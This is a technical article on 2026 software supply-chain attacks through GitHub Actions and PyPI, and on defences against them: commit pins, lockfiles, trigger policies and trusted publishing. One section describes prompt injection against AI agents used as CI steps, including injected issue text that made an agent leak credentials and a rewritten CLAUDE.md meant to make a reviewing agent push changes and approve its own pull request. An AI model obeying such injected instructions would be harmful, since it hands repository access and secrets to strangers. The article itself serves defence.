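LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a common way to call language models from different companies. Its developers checked their code with the scanner Trivy on CircleCI, a competitor of GitHub Actions. A hostile version of Trivy could read their PyPI password, which it did not need for scanning. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three causes: the pipeline installed Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, all steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases.

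On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI. Both versions contained malware that collected credentials from the machines that installed them. The malware was not in LiteLLM's main branch, so a review of the source code there would not have found it.

Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is more plausible because, at LiteLLM's normal rate of 15 to 20 million installations a week, 40 minutes would produce at most about 80,000 downloads, even if every user received a malicious version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations during the attack had no pinned version and so received the newest one.

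A download doesn't prove a theft, since automated systems often install the same package many times. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the LiteLLM attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines. But it reconstructed these figures from signs of exposure and said they need independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).

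The same campaign hit other projects. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces it from Trivy to a worm that spread through npm packages, then to KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM and the Telnyx package. Microsoft (2026) found it in April in the npm package for the command-line tool of Bitwarden, a password manager. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals developers' publishing credentials and the attackers use them to infect more packages, which steal more credentials.

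In a separate compromise of LiteLLM in October 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub login tokens to submit and approve malicious releases (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). An approval step offers little protection if the attacker can also approve the release. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces the token theft to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked.

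### actions-cool/issues-helper, May 2026

The action `actions-cool/issues-helper` automates work on issues, the bug reports and requests that users file on GitHub. In May 2026, attackers moved every tag in its real repository to an impostor commit, which was not part of the repository's normal history. Fifteen tags of a second action from the same publisher, `maintain-one-comment`, received the same malware.

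When a workflow called one of these tags, the hostile code downloaded a JavaScript runtime, read the memory of `Runner.Worker` and sent the credentials it found to an outside server. The Hacker News reports that the same server appeared in attacks on a group of npm packages and the security company Socket treats the incidents as related.

Nobody had confirmed how the attackers got write access. GitHub disabled the repository, which stopped new downloads but also broke the workflows that depended on it. The Hacker News does not report how long the tags were malicious, or how many projects used the action or lost secrets. It quotes StepSecurity, which analysed the attack, as saying that only workflows pinned to a known good hash were safe.

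### AI agents as workflow steps

Some projects now use an AI agent as a workflow step to sort issues or review pull requests. The workflow gives a language model instructions, the issue or pull request, and tools, such as commands that edit files or post comments. The model receives all of this as text, and developers have no fully reliable way to stop it from following instructions written by a stranger. If an attacker puts an instruction in a comment, the agent may therefore carry it out with the job's credentials.

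This resembles inserting an issue title into a shell command but is harder to prevent. A developer can store the title in a variable so that the shell never interprets it as a command, but an agent that sorts issues has to interpret the title to do its work.

In December 2025, the security company Aikido showed that several vendors' agents were vulnerable in this way, including one that Google used for its Gemini CLI project. When Aikido tested a copy of Google's workflow, instructions in an issue led the agent to write its credentials into that issue, where anyone could have read them if the project were public. Google fixed the workflow after Aikido reported the problem.

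A few months later, an attacker tried instruction injection on a public project as part of the hackerbot-claw campaign. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, the attacker's account attacked workflows in at least seven repositories, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog. The account described itself as an autonomous agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, which Datadog treats as the attacker's claim. According to its profile, it scanned public repositories using an index of 47 vulnerability patterns.

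Sharma's analysis shows how many of the routes a single attacker can try in ten days:

| Target | Route | Result, according to Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of software for the Go language | Pwn request | Code ran; token with write access stolen |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Altered script, started by a comment that anyone could post | Code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Command in a branch name | Code probably ran |
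| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Command in a file name | Code probably ran |
| ambient-code/platform | Instructions to an AI reviewer | Agent refused |
| Trivy | Pwn request | Access token stolen; repository taken over |
| RustPython, a version of Python | Command in a branch name | Injected command ran, but the main payload failed |

Sharma's totals range from four to six successes out of seven, depending on how the doubtful cases are counted. For the Datadog project, he infers success from a gap of about two and a half minutes in the log and from the urgent fixes that followed. Datadog says its existing controls stopped the attack. It could examine its own systems, but it also has an interest in the more favourable account, and the public log doesn't show which account is correct.

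The attempt on `ambient-code/platform` targeted a workflow in which the coding agent Claude Code reviewed pull requests. The agent read the project's instructions from `CLAUDE.md`. In a pull request, the attacker replaced them with instructions to change the project's front page, push the change and post a comment approving the pull request. The workflow used `pull_request_target`, loaded the attacker's version of the file and let any GitHub user start the agent with a token that could write to the repository.

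The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the instructions as an attack and warned the maintainers in its review. The attacker then disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines, and the agent refused those too. Two attempts against one model don't show how it would respond to better disguised instructions. The workflow also limited the agent to a few commands for reading issues and pull requests and posting comments. If the agent had followed the instructions, it could have posted the false approval, but it could not have edited the front page or pushed a commit.

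## Fixing which action code runs with commit pins and lockfiles

In the attacks on `tj-actions/changed-files` and `trivy-action`, attackers moved existing tags to malicious commits, and projects that used those tags ran the malicious code. A project can prevent this by pinning each action to a specific commit, either in the workflow or in a lockfile.

### Ways to name an action

The runner looks up the exact text after the `@` sign and does not interpret it as a version number. According to *What should @v1 mean?* (Houwing, 2026), action authors are supposed by convention to give each release its own tag, such as `v1.2.0`, and move the major tag `v1` to every new compatible release. A workflow that calls `@v1` gets the newest release only if the author has moved the tag.

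| Reference in the workflow | Example | Who can change the code behind it? | Does it fix nested actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | `@main` | Anyone who can push to the action's repository | No |
| Major tag | `@v4` | The same people; authors move it routinely | No |
| Exact tag | `@v4.2.2` | The same people, though authors rarely move it | No |
| Exact tag of an immutable release | `@v4.2.2` | Nobody | No |
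| Full commit hash | `@` and 40 characters | Nobody | No |
| Any tag or branch, with a lockfile | `@v4` | Only the project, by editing its lockfile | Yes |

Referencing an action by branch is the riskiest choice, even without an attacker. Houwing gives the example of an author who starts work on the next major version in a branch called `v3`. Any workflow that calls `@v3` then runs unfinished code. If the author later creates a tag with the same name, it is not obvious whether a workflow gets the branch or the tag.

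Anyone with write access can move an exact tag as easily as a major tag, and the Trivy attacker moved exact tags.

GitHub lets authors make their releases immutable. Once an author turns on the setting, nobody can move or delete the tag of a newly published release or replace its attached files. Earlier releases stay mutable unless the author republishes them. On 29 November 2026, Houwing checked six widely used actions and found that all of them still had releases with movable tags. These included all 58 visible releases of `actions/checkout`, even the latest. For `actions/setup-node`, version 1.0.0 had a movable tag, while 7.1.0 was immutable. A workflow line looks the same whether or not the release is immutable, so users have to check the release itself. The setting doesn't protect users of a major-version tag, because authors need to keep moving that tag.

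Pinning an action to a full commit hash fixes which code runs, whatever the author's settings. GitHub stopped accepting shortened hashes in 2021, as Houwing notes. They are unsafe because an attacker can produce a new commit whose hash starts with the same seven characters as an existing one. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to require full hashes across a repository, organisation or enterprise, according to GitHub.

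### How many hostile runs a pin prevents

If a pipeline runs *r* times a day at regular intervals, and one of the action tags it uses points to malicious code for *t* hours, the pipeline will run that code about *r* × *t* / 24 times.

If the invented company's pipeline runs 20 times a day and calls each action by a tag, it would have run malicious code 20 × 12 / 24 = 10 times during the 12-hour `trivy-action` attack in March 2026. It would have done so about 18 times during the 22-hour `tj-actions/changed-files` attack and about three times during the four hours when `setup-trivy` was compromised. A pipeline that had already pinned each action, including nested ones, to a clean commit would not have run the malicious code.

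Real pipelines don't run at regular intervals, so the time of day also matters. The `trivy-action` tags began pointing to malicious code at 17:43 UTC. A team in London that made all 20 of its runs between nine and five would have avoided the attack. A team in California working the same local hours would have run the malicious code about 16 times.

Using an action infrequently is weak protection, because a single hostile run is enough to steal every secret the job can reach. A job that runs once a day, at an arbitrary hour, has an even chance of a hostile run during a 12-hour attack.

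The calculation assumes that the project pinned the action before the attack. A team that looks up the hash while the tag points to the attacker's commit pins that commit, and may keep running it after the maintainers repair the tag.

### GitHub's lockfile for actions

Commit hashes make workflows hard to read, and pinning a composite action to one doesn't pin the actions it calls. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub planned to solve both problems with a `dependencies:` section inside each workflow file, listing the commit of every direct and nested action. In GitHub's public discussion of the plan, *Help Shape Workflow Dependency Locking*, some developers asked for a separate file instead, so that they could assign specific reviewers to it and keep long lists of hashes out of their workflow edits. The version GitHub released in October uses a separate file, `.github/workflows/actions.lock`.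 GitHub credited four outside developers with helping to shape it, including Nesbitt, Houwing and Proulx.

The `gh actions-lock` command, an extension to GitHub's command-line tool, writes the lockfile. It looks up the commit behind each tag or branch, including those of nested actions, and records it. If the workflows already contain hashes, the command can replace them with readable version tags. In van Kemenade's project, it replaced the hash of `actions/checkout` with `v7.0.1` in the workflow and put the hash in the lockfile.

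For the invented company's chat action, the lockfile might look like this, with the hash cut short:

```yaml
version: 'v0.0.3'
workflows:
  '.github/workflows/release.yml':
    - 'chat-tools/notify@v2.1.0'
dependencies:
  'chat-tools/notify@v2.1.0':
    ref: 'v2.1.0'
    commit: 'sha1-8d41...'
    owner_id: 1234567
    repo_id: 7654321
```

The first line gives the version of the file format. Under `workflows`, the file lists the actions that each workflow uses, and under `dependencies` it has one entry per action with four fields:

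- `ref` is the tag or branch that the workflow names.
- `commit` is the hash of the commit that GitHub should run, preceded by the name of the hash function.
- `owner_id` is the number GitHub assigned to the account that owns the action.
- `repo_id` is the number GitHub assigned to the action's repository.

The two numbers help protect against a repository name passing to a different owner. As re_taro_ explains, they make it possible to detect that someone deleted a repository and another now exists under the same name.

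When a workflow with a lockfile entry runs, GitHub fetches the recorded commit, even if the tag has since moved. According to re_taro_'s restatement of GitHub's documentation, the locked commit must also be reachable from the recorded tag or branch, meaning that it is either the current commit of that tag or branch or one of that commit's ancestors. After a normal release, the older commit is still reachable, so the project can keep running it. An impostor commit, which exists only in a fork, is normally not reachable.

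The earlier third-party tools could check a lockfile only in a workflow step. Nesbitt points out that the runner had already downloaded the actions by then. A JavaScript action can also have cleanup code that runs at the end of a job, even if the check has failed. GitHub applies its own lockfile before the first step starts.

According to GitHub, teams can adopt the lockfile one workflow at a time, and administrators can require it with the "Require lockfile" policy. The command `gh actions-lock --verify` compares the lockfile with the workflows and the actions' repositories without changing anything. Van Kemenade runs it as a separate job alongside his other code checks.

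### When the workflow and the lockfile disagree

A team can configure GitHub to reject a pull request if `--verify` fails. But the documentation didn't make clear what happens if a workflow runs anyway when the two files don't match, so the developer re_taro_ tested this in November 2026. re_taro_ put a correct lockfile on the main branch of a test repository, then created seven branches, each with one change. The test workflow printed a line, called `actions/checkout@v4.2.2` and printed another line, so the log would show how far each run got.

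| Change on the branch | Finding of `--verify` | What happened to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow names v4.2.1; lockfile still has v4.2.2 | `ref-changed`, `stale` | Never started |
| Workflow calls a second action that is not in the lockfile | `not-pinned` | Never started |
| Lockfile has v4.2.1; workflow still names v4.2.2 | `ref-changed`, `stale` | Never started |
| Lockfile gives the commit before v4.2.2 | `tag-commit-mismatch` | Succeeded, with the older commit |
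| Lockfile gives a commit from another action's repository | `unreachable-pin` | Failed during setup |
| Lockfile has an extra entry that no workflow uses | `stale` | Succeeded; the entry had no effect |
| A new workflow is not in the lockfile | `not-pinned` | Succeeded; GitHub looked up the tag as before |

The results were the same for pushes and pull requests. If an entry is missing, GitHub refuses to start the run, much as a package manager does in strict mode, rather than falling back on the tag. The error message includes the missing entry and an instruction to run `gh actions-lock`, but re_taro_ could see it only on GitHub's website. The command-line tool reported only a probable problem with the workflow file, which could confuse a team that monitors its builds with a script.

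The run that failed during setup had a commit from `actions/setup-node` in the entry for `actions/checkout`. The runner could not find that commit in the `checkout` repository and stopped before the first step. The failure doesn't show how GitHub treats an impostor commit, which the runner might well find because forks share storage with the original repository. Only the reachability rule would then block it.

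The older commit matters most for security. To simulate tampering, re_taro_ edited the lockfile by hand and replaced the commit of v4.2.2 with its parent. The workflow still named v4.2.2, but the run used the older code and succeeded, because the parent is part of the tag's history and so satisfies the reachability rule. `--verify` did report the mismatch. GitHub probably can't require an exact match at run time, because a project that locked `v4` last month should be able to keep last month's commit after the author moves the tag.

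Someone who can edit the lockfile could therefore return an action to an older release with a known vulnerability, while the workflow still shows the patched version. A reviewer who looks only at version numbers would miss the change. A team can prevent this by requiring `--verify` to pass before every merge and by reviewing changes to `actions.lock` as carefully as code changes.

The new workflow in the last row ran without any protection, because gradual adoption of lockfiles requires that unlocked workflows still run. If a developer adds a workflow and forgets to lock it, the tags it references can still move, and the run gives no warning. The "Require lockfile" policy is meant for this case.

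### Code that a pin leaves open

A commit hash alone can point to an impostor commit, so before pinning an action to a hash, a team should open that commit in the action's own repository on GitHub. GitHub displays a warning there if the commit belongs to none of the repository's branches. zizmor, a security tool that scans workflow files for known weaknesses, can check for impostor commits automatically.

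Another objection is that Git usually computes commit hashes with SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. But they had to construct both files. Nobody has publicly shown how to match the hash of a file that someone else has already published, and GitHub rejects files that show signs of the known technique. The earlier lockfile tools by outside developers also recorded a SHA-256 hash of each action's contents, according to Nesbitt, while GitHub's lockfile records only the commit hash.

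*GitHub Actions の lockfile対応* (songmu, 2026) explains that GitHub's lockfile doesn't fix the version of a reusable workflow that a project calls, so the team still has to write a full commit hash in the line that calls it. The project's lockfile can't lock the actions inside the reusable workflow either. Only the workflow's author can do that, with a lockfile in the repository that contains the workflow. Before calling a reusable workflow, a team should therefore check whether its author has locked the actions in it.

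A composite action's author cannot supply a lockfile. If the author pins nested actions to hashes, every user is protected but must wait for a new release of the outer action to get a fix to a nested one. If the author uses a tag such as `@v7`, users can lock the nested action themselves, but those without a lockfile are exposed, and the composite action won't run in repositories that enforce full hashes. GitHub currently recommends hashes, according to songmu.

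A pinned action may also fetch code that no commit hash covers. Some actions run in a container, and their repository may contain only a Dockerfile, the instructions the runner follows to build the container image at the start of the job. The commit hash fixes these instructions, but if they start from an image labelled `python:3.13` and install the newest version of several packages, the resulting image can differ from one day to the next. An action can avoid this by specifying a prebuilt image by its digest, a hash of the image's contents.

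Other actions download a tool, such as a compiler or a scanner, and may choose the latest version by default. Attackers stole the PyPI password from LiteLLM's pipeline through an unpinned copy of Trivy, and a lockfile for actions would not have prevented this. Many of these actions let the workflow specify a version, and the better ones check the download against a known hash. Even a job that checks the lockfile can have this weakness. For example, Van Kemenade's job installs the `gh actions-lock` extension by the tag `v0.4.1`, which he notes he will have to update by hand or find a way to automate.

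### Updates, alerts and waiting periods

A pinned action doesn't receive security fixes until someone changes the pin. Developers interviewed for *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) generally trusted lockfiles but named delayed updates as a difficulty of using them.

GitHub's update service, Dependabot, alerts a project when it uses a dependency with a known vulnerability. Clermont (2026), in *Is there a composer audit for GitHub Actions?*, points out that it does so only for actions named by a version number, so a team that follows GitHub's advice to use hashes instead loses the alerts.

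Zizmor can fill the gap by finding the version a hash belongs to and checking it against the list of known vulnerabilities. To test it, Clermont pinned a throwaway workflow to an old commit of `tj-actions/changed-files`, and zizmor reported the vulnerability. Zizmor also checks that the version in the comment beside a hash matches the hash. A project that moves its hashes to GitHub's lockfile has version numbers in its workflows again, so Dependabot's alerts should work there too.

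When a new version of a locked action appears, Dependabot also opens a pull request that updates the workflow and the matching lockfile entry together. The reviewer sees a new version number and hash, but has to compare the old and new commits in the action's repository to see what changed in the code. If the project's tests run on the pull request, the new version of the action may run before anyone has reviewed it. As songmu notes, workflows started by Dependabot's pull requests have restricted permissions, which reduces the damage a hostile update could do at that stage.

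Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before it proposes a new version. The attacks on `tj-actions/changed-files`, `trivy-action` and LiteLLM each lasted less than a day, so this wait would have left enough time to discover them and withdraw the malicious code. An attack that goes undiscovered for more than three days would still get through.

Dependabot applies the three-day wait to routine version updates but not to security updates, which it opens in response to an alert. A project that pins its actions to plain hashes gets no alerts for them, so it receives a security fix as a routine update, after the wait.

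Waiting periods also add up along a chain of dependencies. If the maintainers of a composite action and of a project that uses it each wait a week before updating, a new version of a nested action takes at least two weeks to reach the project, songmu calculates.

A moved tag could also defeat the wait. The date on a release page stays the same when the tag moves, so an update tool that measures age by that date may treat a hostile commit as a month-old release and propose it immediately. This can only happen if the tool looks up the tag during the hours when it points to the hostile commit, which is much less likely than an unpinned workflow running in that time. A reviewer could still notice that the proposed commit is not the one the author originally released.

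### Pins that never reach the release branches

Datadog found that 71% of organisations never pin any action to a commit hash, which is the best recent measure of how common pinning is. Such counts will become less reliable as projects adopt the lockfile, because a workflow protected by the lockfile may refer to actions only by tag.

Projects that pin actions often leave some branches unprotected. Many keep a separate branch for each older version they still support, and each branch has its own copy of the workflow files. If a maintainer pins an action on the main branch, the copies on the release branches keep the movable tag until someone backports the change, which means applying it to those older branches too.

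Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, measured how often projects fail to backport workflow security fixes to their release branches. They ran zizmor on workflows before and after each of 1.9 million commits that changed them. They counted a commit as a security fix if it removed at least one weakness and introduced none, and found 69,865 fixes in 24,238 projects. In June 2026, they checked whether the same weakness was still present on each project's release branches.

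| State of the release branches | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file does not exist there | 171,191 | 36.1% |
| Weakness is gone | 78,907 | 16.6% |
| Weakness is still there | 224,392 | 47.3% |
| All release branches checked | 474,490 | 100% |

Of the branches that have the workflow, 74.0% were still vulnerable. Where maintainers had fixed unpinned actions on the main branch, 91.6% of the release branches with that workflow still had them.

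Scanner errors probably explain little of the gap. Two of the researchers checked 200 workflow files by hand and found that 96.8% of zizmor's warnings were correct and that it had missed fewer than 1% of the weaknesses. Abandoned branches are a more serious concern, since a vulnerable workflow that never runs can't leak anything. In a sample of 600 branches, 53.7% of the vulnerable ones had received commits in the previous two years, so the total includes many abandoned branches. But among branches with a commit in the previous six months, Ma and colleagues found that 46.5% were vulnerable, almost the same share as overall.

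Vulnerable branches are also concentrated in a minority of projects. In 70.4% of the projects, the researchers found no release branches still missing a fix, either because the maintainers had updated them all or because none contained the workflow. The other 29.6% averaged 31 vulnerable branches each, and one had 2,971.

Half of the 19,476 deliberate backports identified in the study came more than 243 days after the fix on the main branch. One project, azle, accounts for 5,581 of the 19,476, so the median delay may not be typical of other projects.

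Copying the fixed line from the main branch to a release branch often fails. The release branch may use an older version of the action, which the copied hash would upgrade without warning. Jobs and steps may also have different names or a different order. When Ma and colleagues tested plain copying on 12,000 vulnerable files, it fixed 18.0%, and Dependabot-style updates fixed 13.0%. Their tool, which finds the right step by its content and pins the version the branch already uses, fixed 67.9%, as judged by automatic checks. The researchers also reported 176 such fixes to real projects, whose developers had confirmed or applied 44.

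GitHub's lockfile is part of the repository, so each branch has its own copy. If a company still publishes security updates from a branch called `release/1.x`, a lockfile on its main branch doesn't fix which action code those builds run. The team has to run `gh actions-lock` on the release branch too, and review the commits it records there.

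## Restricting workflow triggers, credentials and network access

A lockfile keeps an action from changing unnoticed, but hostile code can still arrive in a stranger's pull request, in a package that the build installs, or in an action that was already malicious when the team locked it. The damage depends on what the job can access. GitHub tightened several defaults between June and December 2026, but some of the strongest protections are still off by default.

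### Who and what can start a workflow

By default, anyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows. For most events, GitHub reads the workflow file from the commit that started the run. An attacker with a contributor's stolen credentials can therefore push an altered workflow that sends the project's secrets elsewhere.

GitHub (2026) opened execution protections to public testing in June. Administrators list the users and events that may start a workflow, and GitHub checks the list before each run. An actor rule can let someone push code without letting them run workflows, and an event rule can block a trigger altogether. The feature became generally available on 17 September. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that rules can now cover single workflow files, so a company can restrict `deploy.yml` to a few people and leave the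 tests open to every contributor.

Administrators have to write these rules themselves, except for a default rule against `pull_request_target` that GitHub added for public repositories without their own event policy. Attackers used this trigger in the pwn request that stole Trivy's access token. At first, GitHub only recorded which runs the rule would have blocked. It planned to enforce the rule from 2 November, then postponed enforcement to 2 December and scheduled two-hour trial blocks on 9 and 16 November, according to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). Private and internal repositories are exempt, as is GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines.

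That announcement and GitHub's guide, *Securely using pull_request_target*, both describe enforcement as still to come, so neither confirms that it took effect on 2 December. Maintainers should check the rule's status in their repository's settings, under "Actions" and then "Policies".

The announcement gives no reason for the delay and mentions no objections from maintainers. But the block also affects projects that use the trigger safely, for example to label pull requests from forks. These projects have to add a policy that allows the trigger, preferably only for the workflow files that need it. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes this work at the Python Software Foundation. On GitHub's paid plans, one policy can cover a whole organisation, while on the free plan maintainers have to set it for each repository. In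 mid-November, Larson was still converting the last workflows in the `python` organisation before turning its policy on. The security company Socket pointed out that the risk had been public for years before GitHub acted.

The default rule doesn't cover `issue_comment`, which starts a workflow with access to secrets whenever anyone comments on an issue or pull request. In April 2026, an attacker used this trigger against the Python package elementary-data, whose workflow inserted the comment's text into a shell command. Fiedler and Larson report that one comment was enough to commit a malicious file and push a release tag. The project's pipeline then published the compromised release on PyPI.

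GitHub also changed `actions/checkout` in June. Version 7 refuses to fetch a fork's code in a `pull_request_target` workflow, and GitHub has since added the check to older supported versions. Workflows that call a tag such as `v4` received it automatically, but those pinned to an older commit hash have to update. The check doesn't cover `issue_comment` workflows or commands that fetch the same code with Git. Maintainers who need the old behaviour can set `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true`, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

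Since 28 July, GitHub has also held any public-repository workflow run that it considers suspicious. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), a collaborator with write access has to approve such a run in a logged-in web session. A thief with only an access token can't do that. The hold requires no setup, but GitHub has not disclosed how it selects runs or how often it expects to be wrong.

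### What the repository token can do

New repositories inherit their organisation's default permissions for the job token (BoostSecurity, *Default permissions used on risky events*). In an organisation created before February 2023, even a new repository may therefore give every job a token that can change the repository's code.

The `permissions` key in a workflow overrides this default for the whole file or a single job. If a workflow lists any permission, the token loses every permission not listed. A token without write access to the repository would have prevented the attacker in the elementary-data case from committing the file and pushing the tag. It would not have protected any other secrets in the job.

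Maintainers have to work out which permissions each job needs, and a step fails if they forget one. A practical approach is to start with read access to the code and add permissions only to the jobs that fail without them.

### An unsafe workflow and a safe version

This workflow tests pull requests for a public project:

```yaml
on: pull_request_target
jobs:
  pr-tests:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
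    steps:
      - name: Fetch the code
        uses: actions/checkout@v6.0.0
        with:
          ref: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
      - run: echo "Testing ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
      - run: make test
        env:
          REGISTRY_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.REGISTRY_TOKEN }}
```

It fetches the fork's code, inserts the title into a shell command, and then runs the fork's tests with a secret in reach. A safer version looks like this:

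```yaml
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  pr-tests:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Fetch the code
        uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.1
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: echo "Testing $TITLE"
        env:
          TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
      - run: make test
```

The changes, from top to bottom, are:

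- `on: pull_request` replaces the privileged trigger. A pull request from a fork now gets a read-only token and no secrets.
- `permissions:` and `contents: read` limit the token for pull requests from the project's own branches too, where an old default might still allow writing.
- `actions/checkout@v7.0.1` replaces version 6.0.0. If someone later restores the old trigger and the old `ref` line, version 7 refuses to fetch the fork's code. The project's lockfile fixes the commit behind the tag.
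- The `ref` line is gone. Without it, `checkout` fetches a commit in which GitHub has merged the pull request into the target branch, so the tests cover the code as it would be after merging.
- `persist-credentials: false` tells `checkout` not to leave the job's token on disk for later Git commands.
- The `echo` line now prints the variable `TITLE`, which the `env:` block below it fills, so a title with a command in it does nothing.
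- The `env:` block with `REGISTRY_TOKEN` is gone from the test step, because `make test` runs whatever the stranger wrote.

After the last change, tests that need packages from a private registry can't run on a fork's pull request and have to wait until after the merge. Maintainers who want to post test results as a comment can use two workflows. The `pull_request` workflow runs the code and saves the results, and a second workflow, with permission to comment, starts when the first one finishes. The second workflow must treat the saved results as untrusted, since a stranger's code produced them.

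The safe version still runs hostile code, but on a GitHub-hosted runner that code has little to steal. On a company's own runner, it might reach internal servers or leave something behind for the next job, so GitHub advises using isolated machines and not reusing them for later runs.

### Separate release jobs and short-lived credentials

Each job on a GitHub-hosted runner starts on a fresh machine. If a project tests its code in one job and publishes from another, hostile code in the tests can't read the publishing job's secrets from memory. LiteLLM's pipeline did not separate testing from publishing in this way.

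GitHub also lets a project attach secrets to a named environment, which releases them only to jobs that name it and meet its rules. A rule can, for example, limit the environment to certain branches. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes a change that makes a `pull_request_target` run count as a run on the default branch. A rule that admits only the default branch therefore blocks ordinary pull request runs but allows `pull_request_target` runs. To keep those runs from getting the secrets automatically, a project can require a reviewer to approve each job that uses the environment.

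Trusted publishing removes the stored password from the release job altogether. It relies on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving an identity to another service. On PyPI, it works as follows:

1. A maintainer registers the repository and workflow file that may publish the package, and can also name an environment.
2. During a release, the job requests a signed token from GitHub that states which repository, workflow and environment the run belongs to.
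3. PyPI verifies GitHub's signature and compares those details with the registration.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires within minutes.

In the workflow, the publishing job might begin like this:

```yaml
publish:
  needs: build
  runs-on: ubuntu-latest
  environment: release
  permissions:
    id-token: write
```

The last line lets the job request the signed token but gives it no write access to the repository. The large cloud providers accept the same kind of token instead of stored keys.

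Trusted publishing is optional, requires some setup for each package, and works only from build services that the registry supports. npm added support for CircleCI in April 2026, according to GitHub. GitHub considers removing long-lived credentials the most effective step a project can take. Fiedler and Larson report that LiteLLM and Telnyx switched to trusted publishing after the attacks of March 2026. A project that switches should also delete its old password, or an attacker can still use it.

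Hostile code inside the publishing job can request a token just as the legitimate steps can, so that job should only download the finished package and upload it. A hostile step in the build job can still alter the package before the publishing job receives it.

### Caches that outsiders can no longer write to

Since June 2026, workflows that outsiders can start, for example through `pull_request_target` or `issue_comment`, have had read-only access to the main branch's cache by default, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). This blocks the cache poisoning that Khan demonstrated in 2024.

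Losing write access to the cache causes little disruption. If an affected workflow tries to save a cache, the job logs a warning and continues. A project that relied on those saves can fill the cache from a workflow that runs on `push` instead. Maintainers can restore write access with the `cache-mode` setting, but doing so brings back the risk.

Trusted workflows can still write to the cache, so a hostile action that runs in a job on the main branch can plant files there for the release job to use. Building everything from scratch in the release job avoids this but makes releases slower.

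### Human approval before publication

npm has offered staged publishing since May 2026. A package that a workflow uploads stays unpublished until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Credentials stolen from a pipeline are then not enough to publish malware. A required reviewer on a GitHub environment works at an earlier point, before the publishing job starts.

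In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to approve their own releases. An approval on npm's side with a separate second factor would be harder to fake. But staged publishing is optional and covers only npm, and a maintainer has to be available for every release. The French technology magazine LeMagIT saw voluntary adoption as the weakness of GitHub's programme in general, because the measures will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use them (*GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »*, 2026).

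Approval also doesn't guarantee that a package is safe. In the Trivy attack, the hostile source files existed only on the runner, so a reviewer would not have found them by reading the repository. To catch such a change, the reviewer has to inspect the built package or compare it with a second build made elsewhere.

### What workflow scanners find

Several free scanners look for mistakes like those in the unsafe workflow above. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine of them on 2,722 workflows from 388 public repositories of large technology companies, and sorted the scanners' 83 rules into ten types of weakness.

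| Scanner | Rules | What the rules look for |
|---|---|---|
| actionlint | 36 | Mostly syntax that GitHub's runners may misread; also faulty conditions, permissions, injection and exposed secrets |
| frizbee, pinny, scharf | 1 each | Unpinned actions |
| ggshield | 1 | Secrets written into the file |
| poutine | 12 | Seven types, including injection, dangerous triggers and actions with known vulnerabilities |
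| scorecard | 5 | Permissions, injection, dangerous triggers, unpinned dependencies and missing security checks |
| semgrep | 3 | Injection and dangerous triggers |
| zizmor | 23 | All ten types |

The scanners' results often differ, even when they check for the same thing. Poutine reported 107 injection weaknesses in these workflows, and zizmor reported 1,778. Their totals for dangerous triggers were almost the same, at 201 and 196, but zizmor counted workflows that merely use a privileged trigger, while poutine also required a risky step.

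To check the warnings, the researchers labelled 54 of the workflows by hand and found 71 weaknesses of the types that both poutine and zizmor cover. Judging by the published accuracy figures, poutine gave about 14 warnings, 8 of them correct, and zizmor gave about 180, 42 of them correct. A maintainer who uses zizmor would read far more false alarms but miss 29 of these weaknesses instead of 63.

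The scanners did better at finding unpinned dependencies, which are easier to recognise:

| Scanner | Unpinned dependencies reported in 2,722 workflows | Correct warnings in the hand-checked sample | Share of the sample's 330 cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| frizbee | 8,020 | 100% | 73% |
| pinny | 9,811 | 99% | 87% |
| scharf | 10,202 | 99% | 90% |
| scorecard | 11,347 | 89% | 98% |
| zizmor | 2,003 | 100% | 14% |

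Zizmor's 14% seems to contradict Ma and colleagues' finding that it missed fewer than 1% of weaknesses, probably because the two teams defined a weakness differently. Fares and colleagues say zizmor's findings concerned third-party actions and container images, so it may have accepted movable tags on GitHub's own actions, which Fares and colleagues counted as unpinned. They also ran a June 2025 version with its default settings, and current versions may behave differently. The sample is too small to rank the scanners on the rarer types of weakness, since it contained only three dangerous triggers and four exposed secrets.

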